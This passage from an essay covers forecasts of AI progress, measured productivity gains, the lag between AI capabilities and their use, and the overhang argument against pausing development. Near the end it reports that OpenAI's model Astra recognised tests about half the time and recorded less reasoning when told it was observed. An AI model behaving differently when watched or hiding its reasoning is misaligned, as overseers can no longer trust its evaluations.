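| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
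| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were almost exactly right on two of the tests, too low on two and too high on one. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

The respondents were most wrong about revenue, which they underestimated by nearly half. The organisers had given them an outdated starting figure. By the end of 2024, the three companies were already earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, so starting from it would have removed less than a quarter of the error.

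They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise from medium to high its rating of how much its models could help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI connects this with another study, in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much language models help people in biology. If the models could already give that help when the experts answered, the experts' error was a perception gap as well as a bad forecast.

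Other forecasters have expected too much. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, judged that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of its pace. At that rate, two years of the scenario would take about three. The scenario was faster than either man's median forecast when it was published, so the 65% figure overstates the error in their own forecasts.

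On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for the arrival of "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. To qualify, a single system has to pass four tests, including a conversation test and a video game from 1984. The date therefore depends partly on whether anybody tests one system on all four. The median can also change because different people join the forecast.

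Over much of the same period, the institute's panel moved the other way. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, its experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The two forecasts are compatible, since someone can expect AI to matter more while expecting one awkward set of tests to take longer. But someone could cite a respectable forecast to argue either that optimism about AI rose that year or that it fell.

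### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

The best study of beliefs about existing AI, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite error from the one Christiano worried about. In the first half of 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, paid 16 experienced programmers to do 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The programmers listed their tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

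The table converts the results into minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Who estimated it | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts | 62 minutes |
| The programmers, beforehand | 76 minutes |
| The programmers, afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured in the experiment | 119 minutes |

The programmers took one and a half times as long as they had expected, and after months of experience they still thought AI had saved them time. The outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, although METR had explained the experiment to them and offered to pay them for accuracy. Because the study had only 16 programmers, the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%.

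These programmers overestimated how much time they saved, which is not the same as overestimating what the models could do. Becker and colleagues thought that better prompts, a better scaffold or further training might have made AI useful in the same setting. If so, the programmers could have overestimated how much AI was helping them while underestimating how much it could have helped. The setting was also hard for AI, because the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the programmers already knew them very well.

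On simpler work, people can underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes an earlier trial in which every programmer wrote the same small web server. Those who used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, guessed that it had made them about 35% more productive, but they had finished 56% faster than those without it. The task was short and self-contained, so they didn't have to fit the AI's code into a large existing program.

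Doctors, too, seem to be poor judges of their own time. In a study of 252 doctors who used AI software to draft their notes, 86.5% thought they were spending less time on notes, but their impressions had no overall connection with the measured changes in time. Lobentanzer also gives an example of people overrating an existing system's accuracy. Epic had reported that its program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it between 76% and 83% of the time. When outside researchers tested the program on more than 38,000 hospital stays, it did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The program wasn't a language model, but hospitals across the United States were using it.

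METR began repeating its experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools and 57 programmers, who did more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that the ten programmers who had also taken part in the original experiment now took 18% less time when they could use AI, and that the 47 new ones took 4% less. Chance could explain either result, since the plausible ranges run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

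METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would cut the total from 10 hours to 7.5, a saving of 25%. If the programmer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the experiment will find no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

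So the original slowdown has probably turned into a gain, but nobody knows how large it is or whether programmers now overestimate it. METR (2026) also asked 349 technical workers about their own gains between February and April 2026. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, although the project hardly needs one.

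Someone three times as fast would finish a 100-minute task in 33 minutes. The repeat experiment implies 82 minutes for one group and 96 for the other. The comparison is unfair to the workers, who were different people from those in the experiment and did different tasks. Still, METR has reasons to doubt their answers. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported smaller gains than any other group. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains. It could see the finished work of two, and was confident that both had overstated the value of that work.

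### Old models in new papers

People who rarely use AI may learn about it from research papers or from news reports about those papers. A paper that tested an old model can report its results accurately and still give readers an outdated idea of AI. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how common this is. They searched a research database for papers published from January 2022 to early April 2026, found 112,303 candidates, and kept 18,574 that tested named language models on practical work such as medicine, law, programming and teaching. An AI model did most of the reading, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

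The researchers compared the best model tested in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time. They measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. The median gap was 10.45 points among the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate it. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 7.9 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

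The size of the gap depends heavily on when the researchers ran their tests, and only 18% of the papers with readable full text gave the test date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, then tried different assumptions.

| When the tests took place | Median gap |
|---|---|
| On the day of publication, unless the paper gives a date | 14.84 points |
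| 180 days earlier, unless the paper gives a date | 10.45 points |
| 365 days earlier, unless the paper gives a date | 3.83 points |
| Only the 746 usable papers that give a date | 3.52 points |

The last figure is the best estimate of how outdated the models were when researchers chose them, though papers that give a date may be more careful in other ways. The figure in the top row is closer to how outdated the models are when the paper is read, because models keep improving while a paper waits for publication. Many papers say only that they tested "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor counted as an old version from 2023. When they guessed the version from the date instead, the median fell from 10.45 to about 9 points.

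An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the model tested. The most common model in papers from early 2026 was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. A doctor who reads in such a paper that AI fails at some diagnosis can easily conclude that current AI fails at it too. The methods section may not help much, because among papers with readable full text on models that can reason before answering, only 21% mentioned whether the researchers had switched reasoning on.

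Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign that papers with negative conclusions used older models than papers with positive ones. One might expect that pattern if old models were the reason for many reported failures, but the negative papers' models were 0.29 points closer to the best model, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. No one reran the tests with better models, so it isn't clear how many conclusions would change.

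The audit also measures what researchers tested and wrote, not what their readers believed. A doctor who reads an outdated paper may also use a current model. *Frontier Lag* therefore identifies a likely cause of a perception gap but does not measure one. To do that, researchers would need to ask people whether current AI can do particular tasks, then test it on those tasks. They would also have to decide how much effort to put into getting the AI to perform well, because a quick test with a plain prompt could make people's low opinion look correct when better elicitation would prove it wrong.

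### From a wrong belief to a smaller budget

Underestimating AI can slow its progress only if it leads somebody to spend less. None of these studies followed people who underrated AI to see whether they or their employers then invested less. METR asked workers in its survey what they spent on AI tools, but it couldn't check whether their beliefs about those tools were right.

People who expect AI to do poorly on a test may still expect heavy investment in it. The panel whose median expert predicted 14% on the programming problems also forecast the capacity of the world's largest data centres, with the median expert expecting growth from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, about 2.6 times as much. The readers of AI Digest underestimated what AI companies would earn, an error that should matter more to investors. Someone who shared their view might have given those companies too little attention,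 but the survey did not record what the forecasters did with their money.

A mistake may also be too small to change a decision. Suppose a firm spends $15 million a year on 100 programmers, and an AI tool for all of them costs $200,000. If the tool saves 30% of their time, it is worth $4.5 million. A manager who thinks it saves only 10% will value it at $1.5 million and still buy it. The same mistake matters much more when the cost is close to the expected benefit, as it may be for a developer deciding whether to spend $1 billion on a training run.

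Average beliefs may not matter much where a few people make the decisions, as they did at the companies that trained the largest models before ChatGPT. Lobentanzer warns that inflated expectations can lead organisations to invest too much. If so, those who overrate AI may partly make up for those who underrate it. Lobentanzer's warning is also an inference from people's mistaken expectations, because the trials in the review didn't track investment.

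A firm-level experiment could directly measure how much underestimating AI reduces spending on it. Researchers would ask managers at several hundred firms which of a set of tasks from their own business current AI can do, and then test it on those tasks. They would show the results to a randomly chosen half of the managers and compare the two groups' spending on AI over the next two years. Among managers who had underestimated AI, any extra spending by those who saw the results would be the amount the mistake had held back. Too few companies train the largest models to run such an experiment on them. For those companies, the best evidence would be dated records of a board or an investor turning down a training run because they underestimated existing models.

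## How far the use of AI lags behind what it can do

A manager who correctly judges what AI can do may still not get round to using it. In January 2026 OpenAI began warning governments about the gap between what available systems can do and what people do with them, which it called a "capability overhang".

### Seven times as many tokens

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) measures use by counting reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working on an answer. In its main comparison, ChatGPT Plus subscribers at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber, though all of them pay for the same plan. Each of their messages took almost three times as many tokens, so they must also have sent more than twice as many messages.

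The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many as the typical subscriber, which the company takes as a sign that the sevenfold figure is too low. But a few very heavy users can raise an average a lot. If nine employees in ten used 5 times as many as the typical subscriber and the tenth used 105 times as many, the average would be 15 times as many.

OpenAI also compared more than 70 countries and found that subscribers in the leading ones used three times as many reasoning tokens per person as those in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. OpenAI concedes that the $20 monthly price takes a larger share of income in poorer countries, so subscribers there may be unusually keen users. That could explain much of the ranking.

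Reasoning tokens are a poor measure of how much people get out of AI, because they measure how long the model worked. Someone who has ChatGPT solve logic puzzles may use more tokens than a lawyer who has it shorten a contract. The count also depends on the model. If a new model needs 2,000 tokens for a problem that used to take 10,000, measured use falls by 80% even though the user gets the same answer.

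A more basic problem is that the sevenfold figure, like Osborne's definition of the overhang, compares users with one another. If only the heavy users found new uses, the use gap would narrow but the ratio would rise. OpenAI admits in a footnote that its measure is "an imperfect proxy" that doesn't capture the true limit of what AI can do.

OpenAI published two other definitions in January 2026, and the sevenfold figure doesn't measure either. *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI can do and the value people get from it, and the report defines it as the gap between what AI can do and how typical users use it.

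Measuring the use gap would require estimating both the share of people's work that AI could do well and the share they give it. For the first, OpenAI cites its own test of specialised tasks from 44 occupations, in which recent models did about 70% of the tasks as well as experts. OpenAI has no matching figure for the second.

OpenAI reports that 19% of active users on its plan for large firms had never used data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that these people may have no data to analyse. It adds that OpenAI can't see how much a country uses other companies' models, and that the figures don't show that heavier use makes a country more productive. OpenAI's main evidence on productivity is a survey of 9,000 workers, in which those who used more of the advanced features reported saving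 more time. But METR's experiment with programmers showed that people are poor judges of the time AI saves them, and people whose jobs suit AI would probably use more features and save more time.

heise online also calls the warning advertising, since OpenAI would benefit most from the extra use. The report offers governments OpenAI's help with schools, health care and computer security. Simo (2026), in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, presents the same gap as the basis of the company's business plan, which she was well placed to do as its head of applications. Heavier use doesn't always pay, though. A Plus subscriber who uses seven times as much computing power costs OpenAI more and pays the same price. The company gains when people move to dearer plans, when businesses pay by the token and when governments come to depend on its services. This interest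 is a reason to look for independent figures, but it doesn't show that the gap is imaginary.

### Counting the firms that use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a rotating sample of firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. At the end of July 2026, 22% said they had, up 4 percentage points since the start of the year (Tran, 2026, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*). The firms' answers implied a rise of another 3 points over the following six months. In the Bureau's series, reproduced in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July and 24.6% in early October. So nearly all of the rise that firms expected in six months came in ten weeks. The figures vary by a point or so between surveys, which may exaggerate the acceleration.

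A change in the U.S. Census Bureau's survey question about AI could easily be mistaken for an overhang closing suddenly. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) explains that until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. In September 2025, about 12% of firms with 250 or more employees said yes. The Bureau later began asking about AI used in any business function, and by February 2026 about 30% of such firms said yes. Taken together, the two series show large firms' use more than doubling in five months, but the broader question probably accounts for much of the increase. In October 2026, an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question. The share of firms saying yes was 24.2% in the first survey with the new term and 25.0% in the second, so firms seem to have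 understood it.

Other sources give much higher figures than the Census Bureau. TechInformed describes a Federal Reserve staff note that compares three of these sources. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) reports spending data from the payments company Ramp. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had been through the bank's training programme.

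| What the figure counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks, early October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| The same for firms with 250 or more employees, average of six surveys | 40.7% | Willison |
| US workers who used generative AI for work, November 2025 | 41% | TechInformed |
| Firms in Ramp's data that paid for AI, September 2026 | over 50% | FRED Blog |
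| Firms in four countries that actively use AI, according to their executives | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| US labour force working at firms that have adopted AI | 78% | TechInformed |
| Graduates of Goldman Sachs's programme who use AI, August 2026 | 86% | The Tribune |

Much of the spread comes from whether a survey counts firms or workers. A town might have 90 firms of 5 people and 10 firms of 500. If 20% of the small firms and 80% of the large ones use AI, only 26% of the firms use it, but those firms employ 75% of the workers. Some of the samples are also unusual. Goldman Sachs surveyed owners who had sought out business training, and Ramp's figures cover only firms whose spending passes through it and leave out free tools.

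In most of these surveys, a firm counts as a user however little it uses AI. In a Census survey in February, about half the firms that used AI didn't appear to use it for any of the tasks listed, according to Tran. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Only 15% of the businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully built AI into their main operations.

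Low use shows a use gap only if AI could have done more. Garcia Luna (2026) reports in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* that most firms that don't use AI say it doesn't apply to their work. A roofer who says this may be right, and then there is no gap. But if the roofer doesn't know that AI can prepare quotations, a perception gap is causing a use gap. In a survey reported on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, more than a third of non-users worried about privacy or security, and about as many worried about accuracy. Roughly a third lacked staff with the right skills, and cost was the least common reason for not using AI. A more accurate model might therefore help many of these firms, but a cheaper one would do little for most of them.

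### The slow reorganisation of firms

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects the gap to take decades to close. *AI as Normal Technology*, his essay with Sayash Kapoor, gives their reasons and treats AI as a transformative technology that will spread as earlier ones did. In a lecture at a machine learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he described four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies build products around them, and early users learn to work with those products. Finally, organisations restructure to take advantage of what has become possible, which he expects to take decades.

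Narayanan's example is the electric factory. Steam-powered factories had one huge engine that drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners first tried replacing the engine with electric power, which didn't work. The benefits came when they brought power to each machine separately and arranged the machines along an assembly line. They also had to train and hire workers differently, and governments had to write new labour laws. All this took 40 years. Narayanan doubts that AI agents will simply slot into the jobs people do now, for much the same reason.

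If firms reorganise around AI at different times, the total effect is gradual even when each firm changes abruptly. Suppose that many firms of equal size each produce 10% more as soon as they reorganise. If they do so at an even rate over 20 years, AI raises total output by about 0.5% a year. If they all do so within two years, it raises output by about 5% a year. Across the whole economy, the gap between what AI can do and how it is used can therefore close suddenly only if something makes many firms act together, such as competition from cheaper rivals that forces them to reorganise, or a product that works without any reorganisation.

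The history of electricity may overstate the delay. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* cites evidence that generative AI is spreading as fast as personal computers did in the 1980s. AI also doesn't require a firm to put a new machine on every desk, and new firms can organise themselves around it from the start, without rebuilding anything. Narayanan himself concedes that past technologies may no longer be a good guide if AI begins to improve itself rapidly.

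### The rise of coding agents

Programming is the best evidence that a use gap can close fast. A coding agent is a language model with a scaffold that lets it read a project's files, change them and run the tests. Anthropic sells one called Claude Code, and also sells its models by the token to companies that make their own tools. Willison (2026) collected Anthropic's statements about its annualised revenue, which rose more than fivefold in about five months, from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026, over $30 billion in April and over $47 billion in May.

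Annualised revenue is a projection from a short period. For customers who pay by use, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of sales by 13, and for subscribers it multiplies a month's payments by 12, according to an anonymous source in a Reuters column that Willison quotes. One unusual month can distort it. A consultant told the news site Axios that a client had spent half a billion dollars in a month after forgetting to limit its employees' use of Claude. That spending alone would add about $6 billion to the annualised figure.

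However, Anthropic's actual sales support its claims. The company published a prospectus for its stock market listing in October 2026, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives its revenue as $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Four times the second-quarter figure is about $46 billion, close to the $47 billion Anthropic announced in May.

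These totals cover much more than coding agents. Claude Code's annualised revenue was $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion in February, according to *Meet the father of Claude* by the investment firm InterCapital. Anthropic's total in February was $14 billion. Some of the rest came from other companies' programming tools, but the published figures don't show how much. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. These customers probably included rival laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers, and their spending is little evidence that ordinary firms were catching up with what AI can do.

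Programmers could start using agents before their employers had decided whether to adopt them. The interviewer in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* describes companies whose bills rose from about zero to $10 million because of individual developers' use. Programmers also do nearly all their work on a computer, and they can often check an agent's work by running tests. Few other occupations have all these advantages. Business users of Claude who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

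Coding agents therefore fit the early stages of Narayanan's account more than they contradict it. He thinks the last stage hasn't begun even in software, where he speculates that firms might eventually write their own programs instead of buying them. Spending on AI is also small relative to the whole economy. According to press reports, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of $67 billion, or about 0.06% of world output. Customers may get several times that much value from its products, but a very sudden change in one occupation can still barely affect economy-wide totals.

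### Better models or better use

The boom was an overhang closing if it came from people discovering what existing models could already do, but if it came from better models, use was just keeping up with ability. The models and people's knowledge of how to use them changed at the same time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and had reached Opus 4.8 by the end of May, while programmers were learning to work with agents and the tools were improving.

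Investment analysts at PitchBook (2026) argue that Anthropic's lasting advantage is Claude Code rather than its models' test scores. Narayanan likewise describes coding agents as products that let people use abilities the models already have. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* instead attributes the company's rise to its early decision to train models for programming, which improves the models themselves.

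It may also be impossible, even in principle, to separate the two causes. Suppose an old model finishes 10% of programming jobs with an old tool and 20% with a new one, while a new model finishes 25% with the old tool and 70% with the new one. The new model adds 15 points with the old tool but 50 with the new one, so how much of the 60-point gain is attributed to the model depends on which change is counted first. Anthropic could still measure all four rates by running Opus 4.5 and a current model on the same jobs, each in old and current versions of Claude Code. If Opus 4.5 did nearly as well as the current model in the current tool, it had most of the ability all along.

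Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 147% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. The blogger TheZvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames models that had fallen behind the competition, and expects growth to recover because Opus 5.5 has put the company back in front. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is nearing saturation. One would expect saturation if growth had come from customers starting to use abilities they had previously neglected.

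A recovery at the end of 2026 would only partly support TheZvi's explanation, because a company's lead over its rivals affects which provider customers choose as well as how much AI they use. By September, more firms in Ramp's data were paying Anthropic than any other AI provider, while OpenAI's share of firms had levelled off, so some of Anthropic's growth may have come from customers switching. Lower prices also complicate the comparison. Opus 5.5 costs customers 40% less per task than Opus 5, so a customer who switches to it has to run 67% more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same amount.

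The most likely explanation is that better models made an existing kind of tool much more useful. Programmers were already using Claude Code, which was earning $1 billion a year in November 2025, and Anthropic's fastest growth came after several improvements to the models. If so, programmers put the models' new abilities to use within months, and there was never much unused ability. That would make coding agents a rather poor example of an overhang.

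### Why developers can invest while others wait

Christiano's argument depends on people investing less because they underestimate AI, but a use gap can exist without that mistake. For example, hospitals might know that a model could do half their paperwork but need 15 years to change their records systems. The use gap would then be large, but if the developer had measured the model perfectly and investors believed the results, the developer would have no reason to slow down.

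Something like this seems to have happened. After meeting other finance chiefs at Davos in January 2026, OpenAI's Sarah Friar called the obstacle to using AI "a change-management challenge, not a belief gap" (Estrada, 2026, *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing*). Mint reports that when only about a quarter of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, Anthropic had already committed to about $900 billion of long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

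These commitments are a bet that use will grow. Understanding AI calculates that Anthropic needs yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions to pay for them. If firms take 20 years to reorganise, developers may run out of money for lack of customers and have to cut back. Progress would then slow, and might pick up again as firms finished reorganising, even though everyone had understood what the models could do.

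A use gap can also help a perception gap persist. Someone who uses AI only to tidy emails has few chances to see it do anything harder. This matters more for voters and legislators than for the companies that train the models, whose staff are among the heaviest users.

At AI companies, use affects progress directly because the people using AI there are building the next model. According to Mint, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. The amount of code is no better a measure of progress than the number of tokens, but it suggests that Anthropic's engineers were using Claude heavily. If AI companies had neglected their own models and then discovered how to use them for research, AI progress could have accelerated abruptly. The same discovery at restaurants and law firms mainly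 increases AI developers' revenue.

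## Pauses, slowdowns and models kept from the public

AI companies could also create an overhang deliberately, by agreeing to pause development. Unlike the investors who overlooked GPT-3, they would know fairly well what their systems can do. But chips, methods and money might accumulate during the pause, and the companies could use them all at once when it ended. This is a common objection to pausing AI, even among people who think AI is very dangerous.

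### The objection and the replies to it

In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months. Later that year Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing among people who all thought AI was dangerous. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, nobody would defend the six months, partly because of this argument:

1. Governments ban training runs larger than GPT-4's.
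2. Researchers go on improving their methods, perhaps slightly more slowly because they have fewer large models to test them on.
3. Chip makers go on producing faster and cheaper chips.
4. The ban ends, and every developer rushes to train a model that uses everything that has accumulated.
5. People face one large jump instead of gradual progress, and they lose the chance to find and fix problems in the simpler systems that would have come in between.

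Anyone who makes this argument assumes that almost nothing is lost during the pause. In the notation used earlier for Christiano's argument, this means that *r*, the number of late years lost for each early year gained, is close to 1.

Most participants also thought companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway. Some feared that the most careful companies and countries would stop while the others caught up. Some supporters of regulation had never wanted a temporary pause. In the discussion of *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay from the debate, one supporter who had proposed that governments start by monitoring computing power and clarifying that existing laws apply to AI complained of a straw man.

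Governments could answer the objection by limiting chips as well as training. The 2023 proposals would have done this in part, since officials would have tracked advanced chips to enforce the ban and blocked exports to countries that refused to join.

Chip production might also fall without a rule, because developers who can't train larger models have less reason to order chips. The best version of this reply comes from wolajacy (2026), an opponent of pauses, who argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that only better chips and growing investment push AI forward, and that a pause would scare off investors for a long time. If so, few unused chips would pile up. Opponents' warnings that a pause will end in a sudden jump and that AI may never recover from it therefore weaken each other. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, wants dangerous AI stopped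 and thinks there is little risk that it would stay stopped for a very long time. She is probably right, but investors who expect a restart would have a reason to keep buying chips.

A pause may be worthwhile even if it ends in a jump in capabilities. The overhang cancels the benefit only if the pause is long enough for a large stock of chips to build up, but too short for safety researchers and governments to achieve much. A six-month pause without a plan could easily fail in this way. A ten-year pause with well-funded research would be much less likely to, although far more chips would accumulate. However, if everyone expects the jump, governments may keep extending a long pause because they are afraid to end it.

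### How much computing power would pile up

After ChatGPT, AI developers drew on spare capacity, including factories that made nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, according to Second Thoughts. The world's supply of AI computing power has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, or almost fivefold a year.

By the spring of 2026 this slack was running out. Anthropic's services failed surprisingly often, and its attempts to free up computing power accidentally made Claude Code worse at least three times, once for more than a month. Elon Musk's company xAI couldn't make use of Colossus 1, one of its two giant data centres, so it handed the centre over to Anthropic.

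If a pause began during such a shortage, few chips would be idle at first, but that wouldn't keep the overhang small. Developers who couldn't train larger models would use the freed machines, and most of the new ones, to serve customers. When the pause ended, they could switch many of those machines back to training. Customers would then get slower or more expensive service, so a company might hesitate to switch too many, though probably not for long if its rivals were switching theirs.

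The size of the jump depends on how much progress the extra chips allow. According to the technology newsletter ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. IFP also estimates that in the past, this much extra compute would have given a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. The table applies this rate to a pause in which developers gain chips but no better methods.

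| Growth in computing power during the pause | Total after two years | Progress regained for each year of pause |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year, about the rate since 2022 | 25 times | 7.5 months |
| Doubling every year | 4 times | 3.3 months |
| Doubling every two years | Twice | 1.6 months |

In the top row, *r* is about 0.6, close to Christiano's guess of a half, and in the bottom row it is about 0.14. The objection from 2023 is therefore too strong if only chips accumulate. If researchers also keep improving their methods, developers regain more and *r* moves towards 1.

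These figures are rough. IFP compared companies that were all working at full speed, and nobody knows whether its estimate holds for companies that have just stopped and restarted. A large training run also takes months, so the regained progress wouldn't arrive immediately. The fivefold growth depended on taking over existing factories, so the top row probably overstates what would accumulate in a pause that started now.

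### What each kind of slowdown leaves to accumulate

People use the word "pause" for rules that would have very different effects.

| What the rule limits | What keeps accumulating | What happens when the rule ends |
|---|---|---|
| The size of training runs | Chips, money and better methods | Developers combine them in one much larger run |
| Research on better methods | Chips, and ideas that nobody has tried | Researchers test the ideas on a larger stock of chips |
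| Chip production | Better methods and money | Chip supply recovers slowly, because factories take years to build |
| The release of finished models | Models that only the developer's staff can use | The public sees months of progress at once |

A limit on the compute used in training runs is closest to the case that worried people in 2023. Such a limit weakens over time as better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. If they cut it to a hundredth, developers could legally train a model that once would have needed 100 times the permitted compute.

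A limit on research avoids this, but inspectors would find it harder to enforce, because a researcher can have an idea anywhere, while a very large training run needs a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town. Developers could still use their chips to train larger models with existing methods. Their models would then improve during the pause, though more slowly, and the jump at the end would be smaller.

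The choice between limiting research and limiting chips depends partly on whether AI can improve itself very rapidly without more hardware. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave this a 10% to 20% chance of happening within three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought it more likely than not. If Kokotajlo is right, a limit on chips alone could leave the most dangerous process running. A limit on chips would do more good if Erdil is right and progress depends more on hardware, but chips that accumulated during a pause in research would then be more of a problem.

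Kokotajlo wants a slowdown but takes the overhang seriously. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says that if the United States and China agreed to stop just before AI could improve itself rapidly, and the agreement later collapsed, they might resume with 10 or even 100 times as much compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, it takes 1.4 years to grow tenfold and 2.9 years to grow a hundredfold. If it doubles every two years, it takes about 7 and 13 years.

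His solution is to make the new chips easy to destroy. Each country could fit its data centres with a switch that lets the other disable them, or build them abroad so that the rival could destroy them without killing anyone. For example, American data centres could be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, both countries would go back to roughly the computing power they had before it. But nobody can destroy what researchers have learned in the meantime, and his plan would have them publish most of it. He and his co-authors give the world a 5% to 20% chance of adopting anything like this plan.

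### OpenAI's pauses in August 2026

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the company stopped some of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI had found its new model, GPT-6 Astra, to be extremely good at hacking, and used the time to improve its security and run more safety tests.

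Public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI caught up afterwards. OpenAI announced the release of Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold, which is far too soon for a large run to have produced it. Checking for catch-up growth would require the company's internal test scores from before, during and after the interruption.

Even with those scores, the effect would be hard to find. If OpenAI's computing power was growing fivefold a year, it grew only about 6% in two weeks. At IFP's rate, that equals about nine days of progress, and the timing of new models can vary by more than that for ordinary reasons. OpenAI could also have used the machines for other experiments while it waited. Only OpenAI paused, so its rivals carried on competing for customers and staff.

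The extra few weeks with Astra were useful, but they weren't enough to fix what the testers found. Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, so its good behaviour might not continue outside tests. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when the testers told it that somebody was reading. As Christiano's argument would predict, they learned things about Astra that they couldn't have learned from a weaker model. But they also told OpenAI that they couldn't judge whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez explains that every week of waiting lets a rival win customers, investors and researchers.

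### Models that only their developers can use

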